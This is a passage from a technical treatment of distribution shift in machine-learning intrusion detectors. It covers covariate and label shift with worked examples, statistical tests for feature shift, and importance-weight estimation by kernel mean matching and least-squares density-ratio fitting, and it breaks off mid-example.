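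When attacks cause the features, a change in the share of attacks usually changes p(y|x). Suppose 60% of attacks and 2% of benign flows show some pattern, such as a burst of failed logins. If a fraction π of all flows are attacks, then

P(attack | pattern) = 0.6π / (0.6π + 0.02(1 − π))

The probability that traffic showing the pattern is an attack is 97% when half of all traffic is attacks, as in a balanced training set, and 23% when 1% is. If a detector learned to flag the pattern, almost all of its alarms would be correct in the laboratory, but roughly three in four would be false after deployment.

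Weighting by features cannot fix this. The pattern occurs in 31% of source flows and 2.6% of target flows, so its importance weight is about 0.08, and the weight for all other flows is about 1.4. Attacks and benign flows that show the pattern receive the same weight, so 97% of the weighted pattern flows are still attacks. The weighted training set contains 31% attacks, compared with 1% in the target.

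The correct weight under label shift depends on the label. Wen, Betken and Hang (2023), in *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation*, start from the joint ratio p_target(x, y) / p_source(x, y), which reduces to the ratio of the feature densities under covariate shift and to the ratio of the class shares under label shift. Here the class ratios are 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for attacks and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for benign flows.

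Researchers often create label shift when they prepare data. Attacks make up 4% of flows in Atif and Ali's version of UNSW-NB15 and 12% in their version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. At those rates, a flow with the pattern above would be an attack with probability 55% in the first dataset and 80% in the second. Atif and Ali balanced their samples, which removes this difference from their comparison, but an operator who trained a detector on a balanced sample and deployed it on ordinary traffic would reintroduce label shift.

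A change in benign traffic alone can also alter p(y|x). Suppose 1 in 100 large overnight transfers is data theft. If a company starts remote backups that make benign transfers of this kind eight times as common, while the number of thefts stays the same, the proportion falls to about 1 in 800. Covariate shift holds exactly only if attacks and benign flows with the same features become more or less common by the same factor, which will seldom be exactly true on a real network.

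However, a departure from the assumption does not always change the best decision. A classifier that aims to minimise errors would call the transfers benign at either rate. The failed-login pattern is more likely than not to be an attack as long as attacks exceed 3.2% of traffic, so the classifier should still flag those flows if attacks fell from 50% of traffic to 10%.

Covariate shift and label shift coincide when the features completely determine the label, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. When the features almost determine the label, covariate shift can still be a good approximation. For example, if a pattern appears in 99.9% of attacks and 0.01% of benign flows, a flow with that pattern has a more than 99.9% probability of being an attack when half of all flows are attacks, and still a 99% probability when only 1% are.

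Detectors can reach near-perfect scores within a single dataset because of how the testbed was built, so such scores do not show that intrusion data belongs in this category. The time-to-live counter in UNSW-NB15 is an example. Atif and Ali explain that different machines generated the benign and attack traffic, so a model can learn to recognise the machine and score almost perfectly. On another network, the same counter values belong to other machines, and the learned relation between feature and label no longer holds.

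### New attacks, imitation and changed measurements

Moreno-Torres and colleagues call network intrusion detection an adversarial problem, in which an opponent changes the data to get past the classifier and can cause any type of shift. In *Learning Invariant Representation for Malicious Network Traffic Detection*, Bartos, Sofka and Franc assume that p(x|y) changes because attackers keep altering their malware to avoid detection. For instance, attackers can change the length of a web address by adding a subdirectory, or raise the byte count by sending an extra data structure.

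Their data came from the web traffic of 80 companies in 2015, with each example combining all of a user's connections to one host. The training set had eight malware families and the test set had more than 32. The share of malicious examples also fell, from about 16% in training to 0.9% in testing. Neither covariate shift nor label shift alone describes this combined change. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes the medical equivalent, in which a shift changes how a disease produces a symptom, so doctors can no longer use that symptom to detect the disease.

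Importance weighting does especially badly when attackers deliberately imitate benign traffic. Suppose attacks make up 10% of both source and target traffic. In the source, one region of the feature space holds 20% of benign flows and no attacks. On the target network, attackers shape their traffic so that half of it falls in this region. The region's share of all flows rises from 18% to 23%, so its importance weight is 1.28. Every training flow that receives this weight is benign, so weighted training pushes the classifier harder to label flows in the region as benign, although 22% of them on the target network are attacks.

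Something similar may explain the worst result in Atif and Ali's study, in which detectors trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 found less than 4% of the attacks in UNSW-NB15. The attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are mostly floods and repeated login attempts, so a model trained on them may learn to treat high volume as the sign of an attack. Many of the attacks in UNSW-NB15 are low-volume probes and exploits that resemble ordinary connections. Atif and Ali did not verify this explanation, which would require measuring recall for each attack type.

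The probability of attack can also change because of a factor that the features do not record. Storkey observes that traffic on a university network varies over the year as different groups of students come and go. Suppose that 2% of login bursts from administrators' machines and 50% of those from student machines are attacks. If students produce 20% of the bursts in term time, about 12% of all bursts are attacks. If they produce 2% in the holidays, the figure is about 3%. When the features do not include the group a machine belongs to, p(y|x) changes between term and holidays. Adding the group as a feature would make the same change covariate shift.

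Storkey calls a change in feature extraction "domain shift": the same connection is recorded as different numbers. If one meter records duration in seconds and another in milliseconds, a value of 30 describes a long session on one network and an almost instant exchange on the other. The probability of attack given the recorded number then differs between the networks, even if the probability given the true duration is the same. Converting the units or using the same meter removes the problem, whereas weighting would treat the two kinds of flow as equivalent.

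Since p(y|x) depends on which features x contains, removing a feature can make the covariate shift assumption more or less accurate. Atif and Ali's results with three feature sets may be an example of this. When they removed only time-to-live, XGBoost transferred poorly from UNSW-NB15 to CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Removing four packet-length features as well lowered its F1 slightly, but removing three more features, which describe TCP flags and window sizes, raised it greatly.

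Atif and Ali suggest that removing packet lengths alone did more harm than good because they carry both useful information about attacks and traces of the testbed, but they did not test this explanation. Transfer in the reverse direction failed even with the last feature set, so removing testbed traces does not make the two datasets interchangeable.

### Testing whether the features changed

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) uses image data to compare several tests for a change in features. Three of them suit flow records well. Each test should use the same features as the detector, since a test that includes addresses or timestamps will find differences that do not affect the detector.

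The first test checks whether a classifier can tell source flows from target flows. The tester trains it on half of each set and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the two kinds of traffic have the same distribution, accuracy should be close to 50%. With 1,000 held-out flows of each kind, it would fall between about 47.8% and 52.2% in 95% of trials, so an accuracy of 60% would be strong evidence of a change.

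That calculation assumes independent flows, but flows from one session or attack resemble each other, so the tester should keep whole hours or days on the same side of the split. Running the test on two periods of source traffic also helps. If the classifier can separate one ordinary week from the next with 58% accuracy, 60% between source and target is little evidence of anything beyond normal variation.

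The classifier can be highly accurate even when source and target flows overlap. In the two-kinds example, the best possible classifier guesses "source" for A and "target" for B, and is right 80% of the time, although both kinds occur on both networks. Accuracy near 100% is more worrying, because almost no target flows then resemble source flows. Rabanser and colleagues also use the classifier's scores to pick out the flows most typical of the target. Inspecting these flows may reveal a new protocol, a backup job or a difference in the flow meter.

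A kernel two-sample test compares the two sets of flows without training a classifier. It uses a kernel k(x, x′), which is close to 1 for similar flows and close to 0 for very different ones. For source flows x₁, …, xₙ and target flows x′₁, …, x′ₘ, the tester computes a quantity called the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = 1/(n(n−1)) Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(m(m−1)) Σ_{i≠j} k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − 2/(nm) Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

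The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the last is twice the average similarity between the sets. If the distributions are the same, the result is close to zero. Rabanser and colleagues use the kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), with σ set to the median distance between flows in the combined sample.

To judge whether MMD² is large, the tester pools all the flows, randomly reassigns them to "source" and "target" many times, and recomputes MMD² each time. If the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, it is significant at the 5% level. The features should be on similar scales, or byte counts will dominate the distances. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size, and Rabanser and colleagues used at most 1,000 target examples for this test. The test also becomes less sensitive as the number of features grows.

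Tests on single features help show what changed. For a numerical feature, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D is the largest difference between the source and target shares of flows at or below any value. For a categorical feature such as protocol, a chi-squared test compares the counts. Because many tests produce some false positives, Rabanser and colleagues divide the significance level by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). With 29 features and an overall level of 5%, a single feature needs a p-value below 0.0017 to count as changed. These tests miss changes that appear only in combinations of features. For example, the shares of long flows and of encrypted flows may both stay the same while long flows become much more likely to be encrypted.

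With large samples, even a very small change can be statistically significant. *Deep Neural Networks based Meta-Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2023) reports D = 0.0128 between the training and test sets of an intrusion dataset, with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁷⁹. The two cumulative distributions differ by at most 1.3 percentage points, and a gap that small produces such a low p-value only with millions of values. With two samples of 1,000 flows, D would have to exceed about 0.06 to be significant at the 5% level. A tester should therefore report D or the classifier's accuracy as well as the p-value.

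Another option is to test the detector's outputs. Rabanser and colleagues found that comparing a trained classifier's output probabilities on source and target data detected shifts best overall. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) applies this idea to traffic by comparing histograms of the predicted probability that a flow is normal. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Such a test focuses on changes that affect the detector's outputs, but it will miss any change that leaves the distribution of those outputs the same.

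### What unlabelled traffic can and cannot show

All of these tests compare p(x) in source and target, so they cannot show whether p(y|x) stayed the same, even with a larger sample of unlabelled traffic.

In the failed-login example, an operator trains on traffic that is half attacks and then finds the pattern in 2.6% of target flows. If p(y|x) is unchanged, 97% of the flows with the pattern and 29% of the others are attacks, so attacks make up 31% of all target flows. If only the share of attacks changed, they make up 1%. Both cases produce the same unlabelled records, so no test on those records can distinguish them. The operator may well know that 31% is absurd, but only from information outside the data.

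In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) describe a similar problem in medicine. A pneumonia detector flags 0.1% of patients in summer and 5% in January. The detector is the same, so the X-rays must have changed, but the detector's output alone cannot show whether it is still accurate. They conclude that the task is impossible without an assumption about how the joint distribution changes.

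Unlabelled traffic can sometimes rule out pure label shift. Under label shift, target traffic is a mixture of the source's attack and benign flows in new proportions, so a pattern found in 60% of attacks and 2% of benign flows must occur in 2% to 60% of target flows. If it occurs in 70% of them, or in 0.5%, and the sample is large enough to exclude chance, something other than the share of attacks has changed. Covariate shift allows any target p(x), so unlabelled traffic cannot rule it out. Ruling out label shift does not establish covariate shift, since p(x|y) may have changed in a way that also alters p(y|x).

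Finding no change in the features doesn't show that their labels have stayed the same. If administrators adopt a tool whose logins look like password guessing in the same month that real password guessing stops, p(x) might barely change even though the flows that look like password guessing are now benign rather than malicious.

### Labelling a small target sample

Checking p(y|x) requires labels for some target flows. The tester groups flows by their features, for example by protocol and by the score the detector gives them, and compares the share of attacks in each group between source and target. Only groups that contain flows from both networks can be compared. In the failed-login example, about 19 of 20 labelled target flows with the pattern would be attacks if p(y|x) were unchanged, and about 5 would be if the overall share of attacks had fallen to 1%, so 20 labels are enough to distinguish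 these two cases clearly.

A tester choosing flows at random would need nearly 800 of them to obtain 20 with the pattern. The tester can instead pick more flows from some groups than others, because selection by features alone does not change p(y|x). Selection that depends on the label changes p(y|x) in the sample. For example, flows taken from incident reports over-represent attacks among flows with the same features, which would make p(y|x) appear to have changed when it had not.

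The groups also have to be narrow. A wide group can contain a different mix of flows on each network, and its share of attacks can then differ even under covariate shift. The tester can divide a wide group further and repeat the comparison.

Rabanser and colleagues use labels to find out whether a shift is harmful. They suggest labelling the flows that the source-versus-target classifier most confidently assigns to the target, then checking the detector's accuracy on them. This can reveal a harmful shift with few labels, but it does not estimate the overall target error, because those flows are the least like the training data. They may also have no counterparts in the source, in which case they show a lack of overlap but cannot be used to compare p(y|x) between source and target. Estimating the overall error requires a separate random sample of labelled target flows.

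Small samples will miss rare changes. If a region of the feature space contained no attacks in the source data and 1 flow in 200 there is now an attack, a tester would have to label about 600 flows from that region for a 95% chance of finding one. Attacks that successfully imitate benign traffic would produce this kind of change, so finding no attacks in a small sample is weak evidence against such imitation.

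Storkey considers it negligent to deploy a model without checking it in its actual environment, and points out that even a few target labels give a lot of information about a shift. He also recommends that the candidate models include one that assumes no shift. For an intrusion detector, this means scoring the unweighted classifier on the same labelled target flows as the weighted one.

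## Estimating weights by kernel mean matching

If a labelled sample suggests that p(y|x) is roughly the same on both networks, the operator can estimate an importance weight for each source flow. The weight is a ratio of two densities, but estimating both densities and dividing usually works badly with dozens of features. Kernel mean matching (KMM), which dates from 2006, solves for the weights without estimating either density.

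### Why dividing two density estimates fails

A kernel density estimator places a smooth bump on every observed flow and averages the bumps. For n source flows with d numerical features, the estimate is

p̂_source(x) = (1/n) Σ_i (2πσ²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / (2σ²))

where σ is the width of the bumps. The operator does the same with the target flows and divides one estimate by the other.

The main difficulty in estimating the weights is the number of features. Splitting each of the 41 KDD features into "low" and "high" gives about 2.2 trillion combinations (2⁴¹), while the training set has only 4.9 million records. With 80 features, there are about 10²⁴ combinations. Real flows fall into a tiny fraction of these because features are correlated, but many flows still have too few close neighbours for a reliable estimate.

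Dividing one estimated density by another magnifies the errors in the estimates. Suppose a kind of flow makes up 0.2% of source traffic and 2% of target traffic, giving it a weight of 10. Underestimating the source share by 0.1 percentage points doubles the weight to 20, whereas the same error in the target share only lowers it to 9.5. Miao (2015), in *Adaptive Learning Algorithms for Non-stationary Data*, adds that a sample may be large enough to estimate the ratio but too small to estimate both densities. For example, if packet sizes have a complicated distribution that is identical on both networks and independent of the other features, that distribution cancels out of the ratio, but a density estimator still has to model it.

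Miao compared the methods on ten small datasets, none of them network traffic, after creating covariate shift by selecting training examples unevenly. On images of handwritten digits with 256 features, weights from separate density estimates cut the classifier's test error by 18% compared with no weighting, while KMM with a tuned kernel cut it by 75%. On a dataset with 60 features, the density method raised the error by 25% and KMM lowered it by 16%. The two methods performed almost equally on another set of digits with 16 features. The number of features does not fully explain the results, because the density method also raised the error on breast cancer data with only nine features.

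Estimating the source and target densities separately can work in principle. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, proved that this gives accurate estimates of target averages if both distributions belong to a family that an algorithm can learn efficiently, such as mixtures of Gaussians. The source density estimate must also be especially accurate, very large true density ratios must be rare in target traffic, and the operator must discard source examples whose estimated ratio exceeds a threshold. Flow records probably fit such families poorly, because many features are zero for most flows and byte counts have very long tails.

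### Matching means in a feature space

Weights that match only the average of each feature, such as duration or byte count, can still leave the weighted source flows very different from the target flows, for example in how much durations vary or in whether long flows are also large. A feature map Φ deals with this by turning each flow x into a longer list of numbers Φ(x). If the list contains the features, their squares and their products, matching the averages of Φ also matches the variances and correlations.

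KMM usually uses the Gaussian kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2σ²)), for which Φ(x) is an infinitely long list of numbers. Two distributions have the same average of Φ under this kernel only if they are identical. KMM does not require computing this list, because it uses only inner products, and the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′) equals k(x, x′).

For source flows x₁, …, xₙ with weights w₁, …, wₙ and target flows x′₁, …, x′ₘ, the squared distance between the weighted source mean and the target mean is

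‖(1/n) Σ_i w_i Φ(x_i) − (1/m) Σ_j Φ(x′_j)‖²

= (1/n²) Σ_{i,j} w_i w_j k(x_i, x_j) − (2/(nm)) Σ_{i,j} w_i k(x_i, x′_j) + (1/m²) Σ_{i,j} k(x′_i, x′_j)

This is essentially the squared maximum mean discrepancy from the two-sample test, with weights on the source flows. The last term does not depend on the weights and can be dropped. Writing K for the n × n matrix with entries K_ij = k(x_i, x_j), and κ for the vector with entries κ_i = (n/m) Σ_j k(x_i, x′_j), leaves a quadratic program:

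minimise ½ wᵀKw − κᵀw

subject to 0 ≤ w_i ≤ B for every i, and |(1/n) Σ_i w_i − 1| ≤ ε

The entry κ_i is large if many target flows resemble source flow i, so the second term of the objective favours a high weight for that flow. The first term penalises high weights on source flows that resemble one another. Without the constraints, the optimal weights satisfy Kw = κ, so around each source flow the weighted amount of similar source traffic equals the rescaled amount of similar target traffic.

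The lower limit of zero rules out negative weights, which would reward the classifier for getting a flow wrong. The upper bound B stops a few flows from dominating training. The last constraint keeps the average weight near 1, the average of the true weights over source traffic. It allows a tolerance ε because even the true weights seldom average exactly 1 in a finite sample.

### The two-kinds example

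In the earlier example, kinds A and B make up 90% and 10% of source traffic but 30% and 70% of target traffic. Let the kernel equal 1 for two flows of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The corresponding feature map sends every A flow to (1, 0) and every B flow to (0, 1), so the target mean is (0.3, 0.7). If A flows have weight a and B flows weight b, the weighted source mean is (0.9a, 0.1b), and the squared distance is

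(0.9a − 0.3)² + (0.1b − 0.7)²

It is zero at a = 1/3 and b = 7, the true importance weights.

Suppose the operator caps each weight at 5 and fixes the average at 1. KMM raises b to the cap. For the average to be 1, 0.9a must then equal 0.5, so a is about 0.56. The weighted traffic is half A and half B. Rule 2 still has the lower error on it (7.5% against 16%), so the cap doesn't change which rule is chosen. A cap of 2 would change the choice, because it leaves 80% of the weight on A and gives rule 1 the lower weighted error.

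Fixing the average here moves B's share of the total weight further from its true share of 70%. With the cap alone, the weights would be 1/3 and 5, and B would have 62.5% of the total weight.

The constraint on the average weight can also hide a lack of overlap. In the earlier variant where 20% of target traffic is of a kind C that the source lacks, the correct weights for A and B (1/3 and 5) average only 0.8. If the average must be 1, KMM divides the missing 20% equally between A and B, which gives unremarkable-looking weights of 0.44 and 6.

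Two variants instead reduce the influence of some target examples. *KMM-CP* (2026) jointly chooses the source weights and which target examples to keep, leaving out target regions that the source barely covers. *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) gives each target example a weight between 0 and 1. In the original two-kinds example with a cap of 5, lowering the target weight of B flows to 5/7 lets the means match exactly with source weights of 1/3 and 5. Both variants make the weights more stable, but they also reduce the influence of unfamiliar traffic on the classifier, and that traffic may be where new attacks are. An operator would have to handle the omitted flows separately.

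### Settings for flow records

As in the two-sample test, the features need similar scales, and Miao rescaled them all to the same range. It helps to take logarithms of byte counts first. If the largest flow is a gigabyte and the features run from 0 to 1, flows of 1 kB and 100 kB differ by only 0.0001, but on a logarithmic scale starting at one byte they differ by 0.22. The same transformation must apply to source and target, because scaling each to its own range would remove part of the shift that the weights are meant to correct.

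Categorical features need separate treatment. For example, ports 443 and 445 are numerically close, but the first is used for encrypted web traffic and the second for Windows file sharing. One option is to give each category its own 0/1 column. A difference in protocol then adds 2 to the squared distance, twice the maximum contribution of a numerical feature scaled to between 0 and 1. Another option is to multiply the Gaussian kernel by a kernel that equals 1 for flows with the same protocol and 0 otherwise, as in the two-kinds example. KMM then cannot substitute a TCP flow for a UDP flow.

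The kernel width σ is harder to set. If σ is very small, no two distinct flows count as similar, and KMM returns almost equal weights. If it is very large, all flows count as similar, and almost any weights that average 1 match the means. The minimised distance is no use for choosing σ, because it is measured with the same kernel and shrinks towards zero as σ grows.

The kernel width is commonly set to the median distance between pairs of flows, but Miao found neither strong theoretical justification for this default nor good support for it in practice. In three simulated shifts between one-dimensional normal distributions, Miao's tuning method selected widths of 10, 0.3 and 2.8, so no fixed value would have suited all three.

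The method scores each width by an estimate of the squared error of the weights. Averaged over source traffic, the squared difference between the estimated weight ŵ and the true weight w is, apart from a constant,

J = (1/n) Σ_i ŵ(x_i)² − (2/m) Σ_j ŵ(x′_j)

The true weight disappears because multiplying the source density by w gives the target density. In the two-kinds example, the correct weights have the lowest J, at −5, compared with −4.6 for the capped weights and −1 when every weight is 1. KMM assigns weights only to the source flows it was given, so Miao fitted a regression to those weights to predict ŵ for target flows. The regression must extrapolate from source to target, which makes J less reliable when the shift is large. Even so, the tuned width gave a lower test error than the median on at least nine of the ten datasets, usually by a small margin. On one of the ten, a credit-risk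 dataset, every weighting method did worse than no weighting.

The upper bound B is often set to 1000, which is loose. With 10,000 source flows whose weights average 1, a single flow at that bound has a tenth of the total weight. The usual tolerance, ε = (√n − 1)/√n, is also loose. For 10,000 flows it is 0.99, so the average weight may lie anywhere between 0.01 and 1.99. An operator who wants the constraint on the average to have any effect must choose a smaller ε.

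A tight bound B on the weights limits the variance but introduces bias. In Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov (2026), *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling*, KMM controlled the error on housing data when the shift was moderate, but under a severe shift the bounded weights could not reproduce the density ratio. They leave choosing B and the kernel width from data to future work.

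### Sample sizes and computing cost

The error bounds for KMM contain the sum B²/n + 1/m, where B is the largest true weight, n is the number of source flows and m is the number of target flows. The number of source flows is therefore usually the tighter limit. If B is 7, the two terms are about equal with 10,000 source flows and 200 target flows. With 2,000 target flows, the target term is only a tenth of the source term, and collecting more target flows brings little benefit.

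These counts assume independent flows. Zaytsev and colleagues replace n by the number of independent observations that would carry the same information:

n / (1 + 2 Σ_k (1 − k/n) ρ_k)

where ρ_k is the correlation between observations k places apart. If ρ_k = 0.9^k, then 10,000 consecutive flows are worth only about 530 independent ones. Sampling flows across many hours and machines is therefore better than taking one long unbroken stretch.

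Zaytsev and colleagues tested the correction for dependence between observations on three datasets of air pollution and weather records, using KMM to estimate a fixed model's target error. When they treated the observations as independent, their 95% intervals contained the true error in 90%, 74% and 50% of trials. With the correction, the intervals contained it in 94%, 88% and 71% of trials. The correction widens the intervals but does not remove bias caused by poor overlap or a change in p(y|x).

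Computing time and memory limit the size of the source sample. According to Miao's analysis, solving the quadratic program takes time proportional to n³, and filling in the kernel values takes time proportional to n²d + nmd, so ten times as many source flows take up to a thousand times as long. At eight bytes per entry, K takes 0.8 GB for 10,000 flows, 80 GB for 100,000, and about 190 TB for the whole KDD training set.

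The simplest remedy is to run KMM on a few thousand source flows and train on those. A random subsample may contain none of the rare flows that should get the highest weights, so the operator can keep more flows from rare groups, provided the groups are defined only by features. This needs no further correction, because KMM matches whatever sample it receives to the target.

Miao, Farahat and Kamel (2015), in *Ensemble Kernel Mean Matching*, instead divide the target sample into parts and estimate weights for each part. The method then combines the results in a weighted sum, as Cheng and You (2020) explain in *Adaptive Matching of Kernel Means*. This suits a large target sample, but each part still uses a single source set, as *Some notes concerning a generalized KMM-type optimization method for density ratio estimation* (2023) describes, so the n³ term remains. An operator with millions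 of source flows would have to split the source as well. Splitting it into ten equal parts and matching each to the target separately reduces the total solving time about a hundredfold, but every part must then contain enough of the rare traffic.

Cheng and You save time by matching only selected target examples, preferring those most similar to the rest. In their tests this was often more accurate than standard KMM, though they used at most 7,000 target examples at a time. The selection looks risky for intrusion detection. In the two-kinds example, the most typical target flows are all of kind B, so matching only those would give kind A flows a weight of zero, although they make up 30% of target traffic.

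Wen, Greiner and Schuurmans speed up the solver with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which replaces the quadratic objective at each step with a linear approximation that is much easier to minimise. Cheng and You give a direct formula, w = (K + λI)⁻¹κ, where λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. This formula omits the constraints, so some weights can be negative.

The constant λ is useful when flows are duplicated. If nine source flows have identical features, KMM without λ determines only their total weight, so a solver could put all of it on one of them. That matters little if all nine have the same label, but it could change what the classifier learns if their labels differ. A positive λ makes the nine weights equal.

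### What the convergence results guarantee

The earliest result concerns the means. According to Miao's account of Gretton and colleagues' 2009 chapter on KMM, if the kernel is rich enough and the overlap condition holds, exact matching of the full distributions recovers the true density ratio. The chapter also bounds the distance that remains in finite samples. Yu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift*, give a slightly tighter version. If no true weight exceeds B and no Φ(x) is longer than C, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true weights satisfy

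‖(1/n) Σ_i w(x_i)Φ(x_i) − (1/m) Σ_j Φ(x′_j)‖ ≤ C √(2(B²/n + 1/m) log(2/δ))

If the average constraint is left out, the true weights are among the candidates, so KMM's weights achieve a distance at least as small as the true weights do. This does not show that each individual weight is accurate, because many different sets of weights can have a small distance.

Yu and Szepesvári therefore studied a more useful quantity. Let Y be a number between 0 and 1 for each flow, such as the loss of a fixed classifier, and let g(x) be its average for flows with features x. They assume covariate shift, independent samples, true weights of at most B, a bounded and closed feature region, and a continuous kernel. If g also belongs to the kernel's function space, meaning that g(x) is an inner product of Φ(x) with some fixed element, then with probability at least 1 − δ

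|(1/n) Σ_i ŵ_i Y_i − E_target[Y]| ≤ (1 + 2C‖g‖) √(2(B²/n + 1/m) log(6/δ))

The error therefore shrinks like n^(−1/2) + m^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many flows from each network. The bound is too loose to use as an error bar. With C and ‖g‖ equal to 1, B = 7, and 10,000 flows from each network, it allows an error of 0.66 at 95% confidence, for a quantity between 0 and 1.

Yu and Szepesvári consider it nearly impossible that g lies exactly in the function space. If functions in the space can approximate g at a rate governed by a smoothness parameter θ > 0, the error shrinks like

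n^(−θ/(2θ+4)) + m^(−θ/(2θ+4))

For θ = 2 the exponent is −1/4, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many flows. With a Gaussian kernel and a g that is not smooth enough, their bound shrinks only as a negative power of log(nm/(n + m)), which is extremely slow. They present this as a warning about the Gaussian kernel, which is the most popular choice.

The warning applies to intrusion detection because a classifier's error rate generally jumps at the boundary between "benign" and "attack". Under mild assumptions, none of the three results covers such a jump when the kernel is Gaussian. A loss that varies smoothly with the features fits the theory better.

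It is also unclear whether KMM beats the simpler plug-in approach of learning g from source data and averaging its predictions over target flows. Yu and Szepesvári's bounds favour KMM when there are fewer labelled source flows than target flows. Adil and Błasiok point out that when g lies in the function space, a different plug-in regression needs sample sizes of the same order as KMM. The standard theory therefore shows no advantage for KMM in that case, and they call for a finer analysis to explain why KMM works well in practice.

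### Reducing the variance

Estimates can be noisy even when the weights are known exactly. With 1,000 source flows and the true weights of 1/3 and 7, the estimated target error of rule 1 has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for 1,000 labelled target flows. Lam, Li and Prusty (2020) observe in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* that the noise grows as the distributions become more different, with most weights shrinking towards zero and a few becoming huge.

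Their remedy combines KMM with the plug-in approach. They fit a regression ĝ to the labelled source data, apply the weights only to its errors, and add its average prediction over the target:

(1/n) Σ_i ŵ_i (Y_i − ĝ(x_i)) + (1/m) Σ_j ĝ(x′_j)

If ĝ predicts well, the differences Y_i − ĝ(x_i) are small, so large weights add less variance to the estimate. The weighted term also corrects bias in ĝ. In the two-kinds example, a regression that gave rule 1's exact error rates on A and B would reduce the standard error from 3.8 to about 3.2 points, with plenty of target flows. The gain is modest because most of the variation is among flows of the same kind, and the features cannot predict that variation.

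Under the smoothness condition with parameter θ, Lam and colleagues prove a convergence rate of n^(−θ/(2θ+2)) + m^(−θ/(2θ+2)). For θ = 2, the exponent is −1/3, an improvement on KMM's −1/4. Achieving this rate requires a regression setting that depends on θ, which is unknown, but a simple default still matches KMM's rate. The same correction can be used in the training objective by replacing ĝ with predicted losses.

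In their experiments, classifiers trained this way had the lowest test error in five of six comparisons on breast cancer data. On a simulated estimation task, the combined method had a lower mean squared error than KMM in four of six settings. The largest gain was about 4%, with 50 source examples and 500 target examples. The other differences were below 1%.

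## Estimating weights by fitting the density ratio

KMM gives weights only to the source flows in its sample, so an operator must rerun it after collecting more source flows and cannot directly check the weights on held-out data. Other methods instead model the weight as a function ŵ(x) that applies to any flow. The main ones are least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), KLIEP and source-versus-target classifiers, which differ in how they measure the error of ŵ.

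### A sum of kernels

The usual model is a sum of Gaussian kernels,

ŵ(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ φ_ℓ(x), with φ_ℓ(x) = exp(−‖x − c_ℓ‖² / (2σ²))

where the centres c_ℓ are target flows and the method has to find the coefficients α_ℓ. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, in *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection*, chose target flows as centres because the ratio is large where target flows are common and source flows scarce, and the model needs most detail there. Adding centres on source flows did not help in their preliminary tests. To save time they draw at most 100 centres at random.

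Choosing centres at random can miss rare traffic. A kind of flow that makes up one in a thousand target flows has less than a 10% chance of supplying any of 100 centres. If no centre is near these flows, their estimated weight ŵ is close to zero, so training would almost ignore source flows of that kind, even if their true weight is 1. An operator can reduce this risk by drawing some centres from every protocol or service, or by adding a constant function to the sum.

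### Least-squares importance fitting

LSIF chooses the coefficients that minimise the squared error of ŵ, averaged over source traffic:

½ ∫ (ŵ(x) − w(x))² p_source(x) dx

= ½ ∫ ŵ(x)² p_source(x) dx − ∫ ŵ(x) w(x) p_source(x) dx + ½ ∫ w(x)² p_source(x) dx

The last term does not depend on the coefficients. In the middle term, w(x) p_source(x) equals p_target(x), so the unknown ratio disappears and leaves the average of ŵ over target traffic. (Miao's score for choosing KMM's kernel width is twice this quantity, apart from the constant.) Replacing the integrals by sample averages and ŵ by the sum of kernels gives

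½ αᵀHα − hᵀα

H_ℓk = (1/n) Σ_i φ_ℓ(x_i) φ_k(x_i)

h_ℓ = (1/m) Σ_j φ_ℓ(x′_j)

The matrix H contains only averages over the source data, and the vector h contains only averages over the target data. LSIF adds a penalty λ Σ_ℓ α_ℓ, requires every α_ℓ to be at least zero, and solves the resulting quadratic program.

The unconstrained version, uLSIF, drops the requirement and uses the penalty (λ/2) Σ_ℓ α_ℓ² instead. Setting the gradient to zero then gives a closed form,

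α = (H + λI)⁻¹h

after which uLSIF replaces any negative coefficient by zero. With 100 centres, H has 10,000 entries however many source flows there are. Even the whole KDD training set, far too large for KMM's matrix, poses no memory problem, because a program can add up H in batches.

The operator still has to choose σ and λ. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes one source flow and one target flow, refits the function as ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾, and evaluates the objective on the removed pair. With at least as many target flows as source flows, the score is

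(1/n) Σ_i [½ ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾(x_i)² − ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾(x′_i)]

and the best settings have the lowest score. Refitting n times sounds expensive, but removing a source flow with kernel values φ only subtracts a multiple of φφᵀ from H. A standard identity gives the new inverse from the old one:

(A − φφᵀ/n)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + A⁻¹φφᵀA⁻¹ / (n − φᵀA⁻¹φ), where A = H + ((n − 1)/n) λI

One matrix inversion for each pair of settings therefore yields all n refits. Kanamori and colleagues searched nine widths and nine penalties this way.

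Leave-one-out scores are less reliable for flow records. Removing one flow of an attack leaves its near-copies in the sample, which makes very narrow kernels look better than they are. Holding out whole hours or sessions avoids this, but the shortcut for computing leave-one-out scores then no longer applies.

### The two-kinds example

Let φ_A equal 1 for A flows and 0 for others, and φ_B the reverse. The source shares of the two kinds then form the diagonal of H and their target shares form h, so H = diag(0.9, 0.1) and h = (0.3, 0.7). The solution is

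α_A = 0.3 / (0.9 + λ), α_B = 0.7 / (0.1 + λ)

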